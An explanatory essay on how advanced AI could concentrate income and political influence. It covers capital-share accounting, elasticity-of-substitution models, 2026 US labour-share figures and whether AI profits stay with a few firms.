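# Extreme economic inequality from AI: how a few people could come to hold most purchasing power and political influence

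## The argument and the terms it uses

Extreme economic inequality from AI is a possible future in which a small number of people hold most of a society's purchasing power and much of its political influence, because they own the machines and software that do most of its work. Several economists, and the head of at least one large AI company, have argued that advanced AI could bring this about. Most households today live mainly on income from work. Employers need those workers, and so do governments, which tax their wages. If AI systems and robots could do nearly all of that work more cheaply, the money now paid as wages would go to the owners of the machines instead. If there were only a few owners, they could end up deciding what the economy produces and much of what the government does.

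The world is far from this level of concentration. *Extreme power concentration*, a review by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output, that no company earns as much as 1% of it, and that global income inequality is falling. The review treats the economic danger separately from power grabs, in which someone uses AI to seize a government or an army, and from the use of AI to confuse the public until it can no longer organise. The economic argument doesn't require a coup, and every step in it could be legal. 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes to concentrated power "quite speculative" but still ranks the problem as a whole among the world's most pressing.

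### Where the argument came from

The argument starts with the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that the return on capital tends to exceed the growth rate of the economy, so inequality keeps rising unless something interrupts it. Milanovic (2014) summarised the book in *The Return of “Patrimonial Capitalism”*, describing the twentieth century as the exception to this pattern. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) described two ways AI can lead to inequality, through the surplus that innovators earn and through changes in what the market pays for labour and capital. At the end of 2024, the blogger L Rudolf L argued in an essay on capital after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can) that money would buy results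 more effectively than ever, while most people would lose their main source of leverage, their work.

Trammell and Patel (2025) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025. They hold that Piketty was probably wrong about the past but would be right about an automated future. Without a steep worldwide tax on capital, they write, "approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest" when automation arrives. A month later, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in an essay of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", as Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*.

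Amodei is an unusual source for this argument, since he is one of the likely owners. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy. But on this subject Amodei argues against his own interest by calling for a progressive tax, possibly one aimed at the profits of AI companies.

### Wealth, income and three kinds of power

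Wealth is the value of everything a person owns, minus what the person owes. Income is what a person receives over a year, from work or from property. A newly qualified surgeon with student loans has a high income and negative wealth, while a widow with a small pension and a large house has a low income and high wealth.

Purchasing power is the ability to buy goods, services and assets. In this argument, it includes spending on both consumption, such as meals, and investment, such as data centres. It depends on income and wealth but is not the same as either. For example, the founder of a private company may be worth a billion dollars on paper but unable to buy a flat until she can sell some shares or borrow against them.

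Market power is a firm's ability to keep its prices above its costs without losing its customers to rivals. It earns the firm economic rent, which is income above what it takes to bring a resource or service into use. Market power does not always add much to overall inequality. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms produce 60 to 80% of America's carrots, but carrots are a tiny part of what people spend. By contrast, an investor with ten billion dollars in an index fund has vast purchasing power but no control over any price.

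Political power is the ability to decide or influence what the state does. A person can have wealth without it, like an heir who lives quietly off a trust and holds no office, or have it without wealth, like a dictator who owns almost nothing but whose orders the army obeys. The heir could use his money to hire lobbyists, and the dictator could use his power to take money from the treasury. People convert one into the other often enough that the two are easy to confuse, but any given conversion may not happen, and the political half of the argument about AI depends on it happening.

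Capital means everything productive other than human labour and natural resources, including machines, buildings, software and AI systems. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners for their capital. Full automation is a state in which machines can do all paid work at lower cost than people. People could still have jobs, though production would no longer need their work. Trammell and Patel, who define full automation similarly, allow that wages might even be very high.

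### The five premises

The full argument has five premises. Their importance varies between versions of the argument, so each is listed below with the claims that fail if it is false.

1. *AI replaces most paid work.* Suppose instead that some valuable goods and services go on needing people. Wages then keep a large part of national income, and Trammell and Patel think that part could even grow, since demand for the scarce human contribution would soar. The claim that owners end up with most purchasing power falls. So does the claim that citizens lose their leverage, because they could still strike and the state would still need the taxes on their pay.

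2. *The gains become profit for a few firms, and rivals do not compete that profit away.* If they do compete it away, AI becomes cheap and much of the gain reaches customers as lower prices. No AI company then grows rich enough to dwarf a national economy. A broader claim survives, because owners of capital in general could still take most of national income with no monopolist among them.

3. *Those firms have few owners.* If millions of households held the shares, directly or through pension and public funds, profits would reach those households however large the profits grew. The claim about purchasing power falls. The claim about political power may not, since a handful of managers can control a company that a great many people own.

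4. *Nothing breaks the concentration up over time.* Taxes, wars, spendthrift heirs and upstart competitors have all cut fortunes down before. If they go on doing so, AI might make some people absurdly rich for a generation, but the claims that the gap keeps widening and that family rank becomes permanent both fall.

5. *Money and control of production become political power.* If they do not, a country has a few very rich residents and an electorate that can still tax them. The claim about oligarchy, rule by a small number of very rich people, falls with this premise, and the concentration of wealth may not last long either.

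The sources differ most on how politics will affect the durability of fortunes. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that innovators will use their growing economic and political influence to resist redistribution. They also suspect that innovators will lose interest in paying for public education once smart machines make skilled workers unnecessary. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier for as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large earnings as a reward for hard work, and voters tend to see inherited capital income as less deserved than pay. Each view could be right for a different period. A country that set up its taxes before the great fortunes formed would be in a much better position than one that tried afterwards.

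A reader who gave each of the five premises a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the full conclusion about a 17% chance. That figure slightly understates the argument's strength, because the weaker versions in the list still hold if one premise is false, and some of them would be serious enough to matter.

### How automation and ownership combine

Much of the economic side of the argument comes down to one piece of accounting. Leave aside income from natural resources, which Trammell and Patel put at around 5% of the world total. Every other dollar of national income goes either to someone who owns capital or to someone who works. A group's share of income is therefore the capital share times the group's share of capital, plus the labour share times its share of wages:

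*s* = *αk* + (1 − *α*)*w*

Here *s* is the group's share of all income before taxes and benefits, *α* is the capital share, *k* is the group's share of capital, and *w* is its share of wages. The figures in the table are illustrative. A capital share of 0.4 represents an economy somewhat like today's, and 0.95 represents one close to full automation.

| Group | Share of capital | Share of wages | Share of income, *α* = 0.4 | Share of income, *α* = 0.95 |
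|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 35% | 10% | 20% | 34% |
| Next 49% | 63% | 70% | 67% | 63% |
| Bottom 50% | 2% | 20% | 13% | 3% |

For the top 1%, the sum is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20% before automation and 0.95 × 35% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 34%, after it. That is a large gain but still far from most income. The group's income share is a weighted average of its 35% share of capital income and its 10% share of labor income, and automation in this calculation only shifts weight from labor to capital. Even if all income went to capital, the top 1% would receive only 35%. Automation alone therefore cannot give a group most income unless the group already owns most capital.

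Concentrated ownership is not enough by itself either. With a capital share of 0.4, a top 1% that owned every machine and building in the country would get 46% of income. With a capital share of 0.95, the top 1% would get more than half of income once it owned about 52% of the capital.

In the table, the bottom half's share of income changes far more than the top's. It drops from 13% to 3%, because nearly all its income came from wages. If total income grew tenfold over the same period, the bottom half would still have more than twice its old income. Whether the inequality would then do harm is a separate dispute.

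The result can reverse if capital ownership is different. If the top 1% owned exactly 1% of the capital and its wages were the same as before, automation would cut its income share from about 6% to about 1.5%. This is the extreme case of a point Milanovic (2017) makes in *Increasing Capital Income Share and Its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*, that a rising capital share is not a problem in itself, even for a strong egalitarian, and becomes one only because ownership is so unequal.

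The calculation holds *k* fixed, but *k* would change in practice. It should measure a group's share of the income from capital, which equals its share of capital only if everyone earns the same return. A modest house and a stake in an AI company are both wealth, but automation would raise the return on the AI stake much more, and richer people hold more of that kind of asset. So the top group's *k* could rise without anyone buying or selling anything.

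Milanovic works out the same relationship for a whole population using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. When the capital share rises by one percentage point, the Gini changes by one hundredth of *R*<sub>c</sub>*G*<sub>c</sub> − *R*<sub>l</sub>*G*<sub>l</sub>. *G*<sub>c</sub> and *G*<sub>l</sub> are the Gini coefficients of capital income and labour income, which he puts at over 0.8 and around 0.4 for the United States. Each *R* reflects how closely a ranking of people by that kind of income matches their ranking by total income. If both matched perfectly, a ten-point rise in the capital share would add about 0.04 to the American Gini.

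The *R*s matter because a source of income can be extremely concentrated and still reduce inequality. Unemployment benefits have a Gini above 0.9, since few people receive them in any year, but the recipients are mostly poor. A rising capital share widens the gap between people only if those with large capital incomes are also rich overall. Milanovic adds that the capital share can keep rising in the way Piketty described only if owners reinvest most of what they earn. If they spent it all, capital would stop growing relative to income.

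The historical evidence for the link is mixed. In *Capital Shares and Income Inequality*, Bengtsson and Waldenström (2018) found that the capital share and the income share of the top 1% had usually risen together, and fairly strongly, across fifteen advanced economies, some with records going back to the mid-nineteenth century. They stress that the link depends on technology, the make-up of personal incomes and institutions, all of which change. Francese and Mulas-Granados, whose work Milanovic also reviews, looked at forty-three countries from the 1970s to 2010. They found next to no effect and attributed most of the rise in inequality to growing gaps in pay. But according to Trammell and Patel, the capital share in developed countries has historically stayed between 20 and 40%, so wages made up most of income and gaps in pay could be expected to matter a lot. At a capital share of 95%,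 wages would be only 5% of national income, and one person earning all of them would still receive less than the owners of a tenth of the capital, who would receive 9.5%.

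## When machines can replace workers, how much income goes to owners

Up to now, adding machinery has also made workers more valuable, so buying much more of it would not by itself raise a country's capital share from today's level to the 95% shown for the automated economy in the earlier table.

### Why machines have raised wages so far

A carpenter can do far more with a hammer than without one. A second hammer is sometimes useful, but a third adds almost nothing because he has only two hands. Trammell and Patel use this example to explain why accumulating capital has not, on its own, made its owners ever richer relative to everyone else. As hammers become plentiful, each one earns its owner less, and owners bid up wages as they compete for carpenters to use them.

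Their other example is a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs a new one raises his own income and slightly lowers the price of everyone's water. If all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they earn less in total despite having far more water to sell, and the benefit goes to the people who use the water.

A robot that could do everything a worker does would break this pattern, because adding robots would add labor as well as equipment. Doubling the number of robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they run, would roughly double output, so the next robot would add about as much output as the last one. New equipment would no longer raise wages as it used to, because it would not need people to operate it.

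### The production function

The elasticity of substitution, written *σ*, measures how easily capital replaces labour. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. *σ* is 2 if firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, and 0.5 if they use only 5% more. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

The usual way to put this into a model is the constant-elasticity production function:

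*Y* = *A*[*aK*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*Y* is output, *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour and *A* is the general level of technology. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns what it adds to output, and so does an hour of work. Differentiating the function shows that one more unit of capital adds *MaK*<sup>*ρ*−1</sup> and one more unit of labour adds *M*(1 − *a*)*L*<sup>*ρ*−1</sup>, where *M* is the same expression in both cases. Multiplying the first by *K* and the second by *L* gives the total income of each side, and dividing one by the other removes *M*:

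capital income / labour income = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*K*/*L*)<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>

So if *σ* is below 1, the exponent is negative and more capital per worker lowers the owners' share. If *σ* is above 1, more capital raises it.

In an economy where owners get one third of income, capital income is half of labour income. If capital per worker rises tenfold and *σ* is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio of capital income to labour income falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the capital share falls to about 5%. If *σ* is 2, the exponent is one half, so the same tenfold rise multiplies the ratio by the square root of ten, to about 1.58, and the capital share rises to about 61%.

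| *σ* | Capital share after the tenfold rise | Total wages, multiplied by | Total capital income, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 61% | 1.7 | 5.4 |

In the first row, the owners have ten times as much capital but earn a fifth of their old income, as in the swamp case. Wages rise in every row, even in the last, where labour's share of income drops from 67% to 39%.

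Even with *σ* at 2, capital per worker would have to grow about 1,400-fold for the capital share to reach 95%, because capital income would have to rise from half of labour income to nineteen times labour income. This would take around 150 years if capital per worker grew 5% a year, or about ten and a half years if it doubled every year. Whether owners will soon receive nearly all income therefore depends on the speed of growth as well as on what machines can do.

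The calculation also assumes that *a*, the weight of capital in production, stays fixed, but automation may well change it. When a machine takes over a task that only people could do before, *a* rises, and the capital share can go up even if *σ* is below 1.

### The evidence that capital and labour have been complements

Piketty's account of the past requires *σ* to be above 1, but most of the evidence is against this. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also cite Oberfield and Raval, who found that, in firms and industries, the value of extra capital falls quickly as more becomes available. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

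Piketty's own evidence came from Britain and France, where capital was unusually scarce in the middle of the twentieth century and the capital share fell instead of rising. Rognlie corrected this evidence for depreciation (the value that capital loses each year through wear and ageing) and for changes in the price of capital goods. He also excluded housing, because a house does not need workers the way a factory does. He argued that, after these changes, the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions, as they should if *σ* is below 1.

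Growth rates are less direct evidence that machines cannot yet stand in for workers. If machines could, capital could expand production without workers, and each improvement in technology would permanently speed up growth. Instead, the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for a very long time.

However, *σ* may be only slightly below 1. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimated it at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other industrialised countries combined, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value of 1. At 0.92, the tenfold rise in capital per worker would lower the capital share only from 33% to 29%. On this estimate, the American economy is close to the point where accumulating capital doesn't change the shares, and it wouldn't take an enormous change in technology to push *σ* above 1.

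Trammell and Patel expect AI to do that. All these estimates of *σ* come from machines that needed people to run them. If AI systems and robots remove that need, the old values are a poor guide to the new economy. That is a good reason not to extrapolate from the past, but it also means the main empirical evidence on *σ* can't confirm Trammell and Patel's forecast, which depends on whether machines will be able to do the whole job.

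### Work that machines leave to people

Workers might still earn most of the income even if machines did nearly all the work. Suppose households want one hour of human care with every basket of machine-made goods, and won't substitute one for the other. The basket costs $100 and the hour costs $10, so care makes up 9% of spending. If automation cuts the price of the basket to $1, care makes up 91%. Economists call this the Baumol effect. A sector whose productivity doesn't grow takes a larger share of spending, because people still need what it provides and everything else has become cheaper.

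Trammell and Patel accept the logic but reply that the effect wouldn't last, because the remaining human work would be expensive and automating it would be profitable. If the economy keeps growing and labour keeps a fixed fraction of income, wages must rise without limit, so any machine that can do the work at a finite cost will eventually be cheaper than a person.

The usual candidates for work that no machine can do at any price are jobs where customers want a human being. Full automation, as Trammell and Patel define it, allows people to keep some of these jobs, as long as the machine-made alternative is close enough that people don't shift their spending towards the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues similarly about therapy and medicine. A system that emulated the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and never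 got tired might well win over people who now insist on a human, and few parents would keep a sick child from a better diagnostic system because it lacked warmth.

The reply works well for medicine, where patients mostly want to get better, but less well for a football match, a funeral or a live concert, where the people taking part are much of what the audience pays for. The effect on labour's share of income depends on how people divide their spending, and nobody knows how they would do that with a hundred times today's income. If they spent a fifth of all income on human performers, carers and companions, labour would receive about a fifth of income however productive the machines became. If they spent a fixed amount on these and put the rest into data centres, labour's share would shrink towards zero as incomes grew.

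### Wages when computers can do all the work

Restrepo, a Yale economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, modeled an economy that has AGI and keeps adding computing power. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food or advancing science, must increase for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or literature, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

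In Restrepo's model, computers end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work because the number of people is fixed. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, the amount of it would stay fixed too and hold back everything else. People and computers therefore don't fully specialise in what they are relatively best at, as trade theory might suggest. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because computers would be more useful elsewhere.

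People keep working for positive wages even when machines can replace them. An accountant's wage equals the value of the computing power she saves. If the computers needed to replace her for an hour could otherwise produce $40 of output, she earns $40 an hour. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise they would be replaced. But neither wage keeps up with the economy, which grows with its stock of computers, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

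Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how long this might take. He puts the computing power of a human brain at between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and that of all the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup>, citing an estimate from 2023. At the lower figure for the brain, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times as much computing power as those computers did. The labour share in the model could then stay above half until computing power had doubled about thirteen times. It is quite possible that AI systems will need much less computation than a brain to do the same job, in which case the share would fall sooner. In the long run, it would almost certainly fall below half in the model, since Restrepo cites an eventual limit on computing power of 10<sup>54</sup> operations per second.

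He also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He argues that some of them could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If they would earn more there, the economy was not using them efficiently. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land and energy, people in the zone have to compete with data centres for them. The guarantee then covers only the combined income from wages, land and energy, so a worker who owns no land could be worse off.

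The guarantee also does not protect any particular worker. When computing power is the scarce factor, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout, but when algorithms are scarce, a new algorithm can replace a whole occupation as soon as it works. Once machines take over the last task that needed a given skill, the wage for that skill immediately drops to the cost of the computing power that replaces it.

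### Can wages rise while labour's share falls?

Average wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, as the last row of the table above showed. The average wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share, so a change that lowers the share still raises the wage if it raises output per hour by enough. Autor and Kausik prove that the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above this level in all twelve countries they studied, so further automation should raise average pay. They attribute about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

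The theorem is more convincing than the estimates. The estimates use a formula that contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars would subtract about 6.9 from that logarithm, enough to turn the estimated American wage gain into a loss. A result about real wages should not depend on the choice of unit. Whether automating a task raises output enough to raise pay depends on how good the machines are at it, which can't be determined from national totals for capital and labour.

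Autor and Kausik also limit their claim to competitive economies. If the labour share falls because firms have gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too, since workers have not become more productive.

An average can also rise while many people lose. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy with three kinds of workers. Wages fall in absolute terms for those whom AI can replace, such as customer-service staff and routine coders. Wages rise faster than national output for the engineers and researchers who build AI, and in line with output for everyone else, including nurses, teachers and managers. The result for this last group is much more optimistic than Restrepo's, mainly because Jackson and Kanik assume that AI never learns to do its work. Their model may be a good guide to a period when AI can do some jobs and not others,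 but it does not describe full automation.

### Whether the share would go all the way

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income but disputes that it would reach 100%. He sees two ways it could get there. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, which he says would make labour worthless, or capital could grow without limit while labour kept some value. Restrepo's model suggests that perfect substitution alone would not be enough. In that model, machines can do any task, but people still earn what it would cost to have machines do their work, and labour's share vanishes only because computing power keeps growing. The case for a 100% capital share therefore depends on capital growing without limit.

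Investors will keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. Albrecht puts that reward at 3 to 5% a year. If the return on new machines falls below depreciation plus this reward, investors stop adding capital and the capital share settles below 100%.

Easy substitution between machines and workers does not by itself give owners all the income, because investors may stop adding capital first. Suppose capital is worth three years of output and earns one third of income, so it returns about 11% a year before depreciation. If the elasticity of substitution (*σ*) in the production function is 2 and technology does not improve, the return falls towards 3.7% as capital accumulates. Investors who needed 8%, with 5% to cover wear and 3% to compensate them for waiting, would stop when capital per worker had roughly tripled. The capital share would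 then be about 46%.

Albrecht thinks AI raises the return that machines must earn even further, because rapid progress makes equipment obsolete. A chip that works perfectly may lose much of its value when a better one comes out. If depreciation is 30% a year and investors want another 3%, machines have to return 33% a year forever, no matter how many already exist.

A return of 33% means that a stock of machines can produce its own value in about three years. That would be extraordinary in today's economy, but robots that build robots might achieve it, and Trammell and Patel discuss interest rates as high as 100%. Obsolescence is also a weaker obstacle than Albrecht suggests. Old machines become obsolete only because new ones produce more for the same money, so the progress that raises the required return also raises what each new dollar of investment can produce. If progress stopped, this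 kind of depreciation would stop too, and the return would only have to cover physical wear and compensate investors for waiting.

Limited land, energy or materials could still end growth. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to eventually account for most income if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Robot owners would then receive a smaller share of income, but the difference would go to the owners of land and minerals rather than to workers.

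Albrecht's middle scenario, in which the capital share reaches 50, 60 or even 70% and workers still matter, is a reasonable guess for the first decades. With the ownership figures used earlier, a capital share of 70% would cut the bottom half's share of income from 13% to about 7% and raise the top 1%'s share from 20% to between 27 and 28%.

### The American figures for 2026

Labour's share of income in the United States is now the lowest on record. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and the year is on course to be the only one since 1929 with a figure below half. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that the share fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025. Corporate profits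 rose from 7.2% to 11.7% of income over that period, which accounts for about two thirds of the fall in employees' share.

Only part of the other 50.4% of gross domestic income goes to owners of capital. It also includes taxes on production, depreciation of equipment, and the earnings of self-employed people, much of which is pay for their work. The official labour share counts some self-employed earnings as pay for work and covers only businesses outside farming. It fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), the lowest since the series began in 1947.

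Most of this decline happened before AI could have caused it. Economists have blamed older kinds of automation, foreign competition, the growth of dominant firms, weaker unions and an ageing population. Autor and Kausik also found that between 1995 and 2021 the labour share rose slightly, on average, in the eleven other rich countries they studied. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that the recent gains in American productivity also predate AI.

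In the latest official figures, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked did not change. We would expect this if the economy were starting to produce more without more workers, but a single quarter is weak evidence. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.4%, barely above its average of 2.2% since 1947, and average real hourly pay rose by 0.7%. So workers are getting less than their usual share of the gains, though these totals don't separate the effect of AI from the older causes.

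The economist Paul Krugman argues in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (October 2026) that AI could lower wages even if it cannot do anyone's job. A large data centre costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people to run it. The rest of the American economy has about $700,000 of buildings and equipment per worker, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs there. In Krugman's view, the money for data centres is coming out of other investment. Spending on them is likely to exceed $10 trillion through 2032, and he estimates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He expects this to lower pay and weaken workers' bargaining power rather than leave ten million people unemployed.

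When data centres compete with everyone else for scarce resources, workers outside the AI industry end up with fewer tools each. As long as capital and labour are complements, that makes these workers less productive and lowers what employers will pay them. This is the hammer argument in reverse, and a real case of the exception to Restrepo's guarantee.

The ten million figure is probably too high. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), published a week later, Krugman says that the boom is crowding out especially housing construction and manufacturing. A finished house employs almost nobody, while a factory needs workers for decades, so losing a billion dollars of housing construction eliminates far fewer lasting jobs than his average implies. The estimate also depends on how much of the money would have gone into other American investment. If foreign investors or extra saving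 fund some of the data centres, that other investment falls by less. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, though Krugman accepted even that only recently. In June he was still sceptical that AI would do much harm to labour, and he changed his mind as the scale of the spending became clear.

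## Whether AI profits stay with a few firms

When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it loses the pay, but the company that built the machine may not receive it. Customers may keep some of the money through lower prices, and some may go to the owners of the chips, electricity or land the machine needs. The split depends mostly on what else the customer could buy.

### How buyers and sellers split the saving

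Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $10 when an AI system does it. If only one company sells such a system, the customer's alternative is to pay a person $100, so the company can charge $99. Of the $90 that automation saves, the company keeps $89 and the customer keeps $1.

Now suppose a rival can do the same task for slightly more than $12. The first company has to charge about $12 to keep the customer, so it earns $2 and the customer saves $88. The machine is as useful as before, but the company can earn no more than the difference between its own cost and the cost of the customer's next-best option, which used to be a person and is now another machine.

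Competition between AI companies helps customers less if something all the companies need is scarce. Suppose many companies have equally good systems, but there are too few chips for all the tasks customers want done. Customers bid up the price until those with the least to gain drop out, say at $70. At that price every AI company wants to sell more, so the companies bid up the price of chips. If chips used to make up $4 of the $10 cost, their price can rise to $62 while the AI company still earns $2. The chip owner then gets $58 of the $90 saving.

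| Market | Price | AI company keeps | Chip owner keeps | Customer saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | $99 | $89 | $0 | $1 |
| A close rival | $12 | $2 | $0 | $88 |
| Many suppliers, scarce chips | $70 | $2 | $58 | $30 |

Scarce electricity or land would have the same effect, though for different lengths of time. High prices for chips and electricity encourage investors to build more chip factories and power stations, but nobody can make much more land. An owner's extra profit lasts only if investment can't relieve the shortage or one producer controls the supply.

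The customer in these examples will often be another company. An insurer that can process a claim for $12 instead of $100 will cut its premiums only if competition from other insurers forces it to. The $100 was also a clerk's income, and the clerk benefits from the change only as a buyer of insurance. Cheap AI can therefore leave some people much worse off even when AI companies earn almost nothing from it.

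### Why there may be few suppliers

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe a large fixed cost to train an AI model, a smaller one to adapt it to each kind of work, and a low cost for each use. One model can edit text, check computer code and give health advice, so its maker can spread the training cost over customers in many industries. A company with more customers has a lower cost per customer, which makes it hard for a small rival to compete.

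Training is also getting more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the most advanced models roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, compares expected spending on American data centres, at 3.63% of national output a year between 2025 and 2032, with spending on the railroads, at 2.24% a year between 1870 and 1890. He expects economic power to concentrate as it did then, since only the best-financed companies can afford to compete.

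An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, see signs of this in AI. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large compared with the market. By their rough figures, OpenAI in 2025 spent $1 billion training a leading model and $5 billion running it for customers, and took in $13 billion in revenue.

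On those figures, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion, while two would spend a total of $7 billion because each would have to train its own model. This is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, so Goldstein and Salib's title claims more than their numbers support. But an extra $1 billion is a small waste in a $13 billion market, and both firms could survive as long as they didn't cut prices to the cost of running the models. Goldstein and Salib expect differences between products to help firms keep prices above that level. Some people prefer Claude's manner or its code, others prefer ChatGPT, and some will pay for both.

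The number of firms that can survive depends on how fast the market grows compared with the cost of training. In the same example, $8 billion is left after running costs, enough to pay for eight training runs. If the cost of training tripled every year and the amount left over doubled, the market could support five firms after one year but only one after four. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster. Recently, the market seems to have grown faster. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, though some of that growth may have come at the expense of rivals.

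User data gives AI companies less of an advantage than it gave social media companies. A popular model collects more data, which could make it better and attract more users, but Korinek and Vipra think such data is not the main source of improvement, and Goldstein and Salib consider it close to irrelevant. AI companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, so good practice problems matter more than a large number of users. Goldstein and Salib say user data could become important again for jobs like an electrician's, where a model might have to learn by watching people work in real buildings.

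Access to chips is a more serious barrier. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for the graphics chips used in data centres. A newcomer that cannot get enough chips will also have trouble hiring, because researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. Large technology companies have an advantage here too, since Google designs its own chips and Amazon and Microsoft have been developing theirs. Korinek and Vipra worry that a company that both rents computers to an AI lab and builds competing models could use the lab's dependence to weaken it.

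AI may also speed up its maker's own research. A lab with better models than its rivals can build the next version sooner and so pull further ahead, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. As an early sign, they point to Google's 2024 announcement that AI was producing more than a quarter of the company's new code. They think the leader's advantage could keep growing as long as further progress does not become too much harder. If a lab built a model that could improve itself without human help, the lab might get so far ahead of its competitors that it became a monopoly.

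A faster pace helps the leader only if its rivals don't speed up as well. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and doubles its pace while its rival continues as before. A year later, the rival would be eighteen months behind. If both labs double their pace, the lead shrinks to three months. Whether faster research makes the market more concentrated therefore depends on how much of the speed-up comes from models that the leader keeps to itself.

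### Why rivals keep catching up

So far, no AI company has kept a large lead for long. When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen labs had produced a model better than the original GPT-4. In a popular ranking based on users' votes, people preferred the top model's answers to those of the fourth-ranked lab's model only about 58% of the time. Korinek and Vipra also note that the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

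Goldstein and Salib expect this to continue because matching a leading model is much cheaper than building the first one. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that quickly, they argue, a competitor could soon have built a second line and competed on price.

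Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. At the end of 2024, it reported spending just over $5 million to train a model far better than GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the $5 million excludes the research needed to work out how to do it. But DeepSeek released the model with open weights, so anyone could download and run it, and other companies could offer it without paying for the research or training. Goldstein and Salib put the best open-weight models about six months behind the leaders, which limits how long a leader can charge high prices for any particular ability.

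A six-month lead can still be valuable, because small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. Suppose a job has a hundred steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job about 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish it about 90% of the time. Many customers would pay a lot for the second model even if the first were free. Anthropic's revenue has grown greatly while free models have been available, which suggests that they do.

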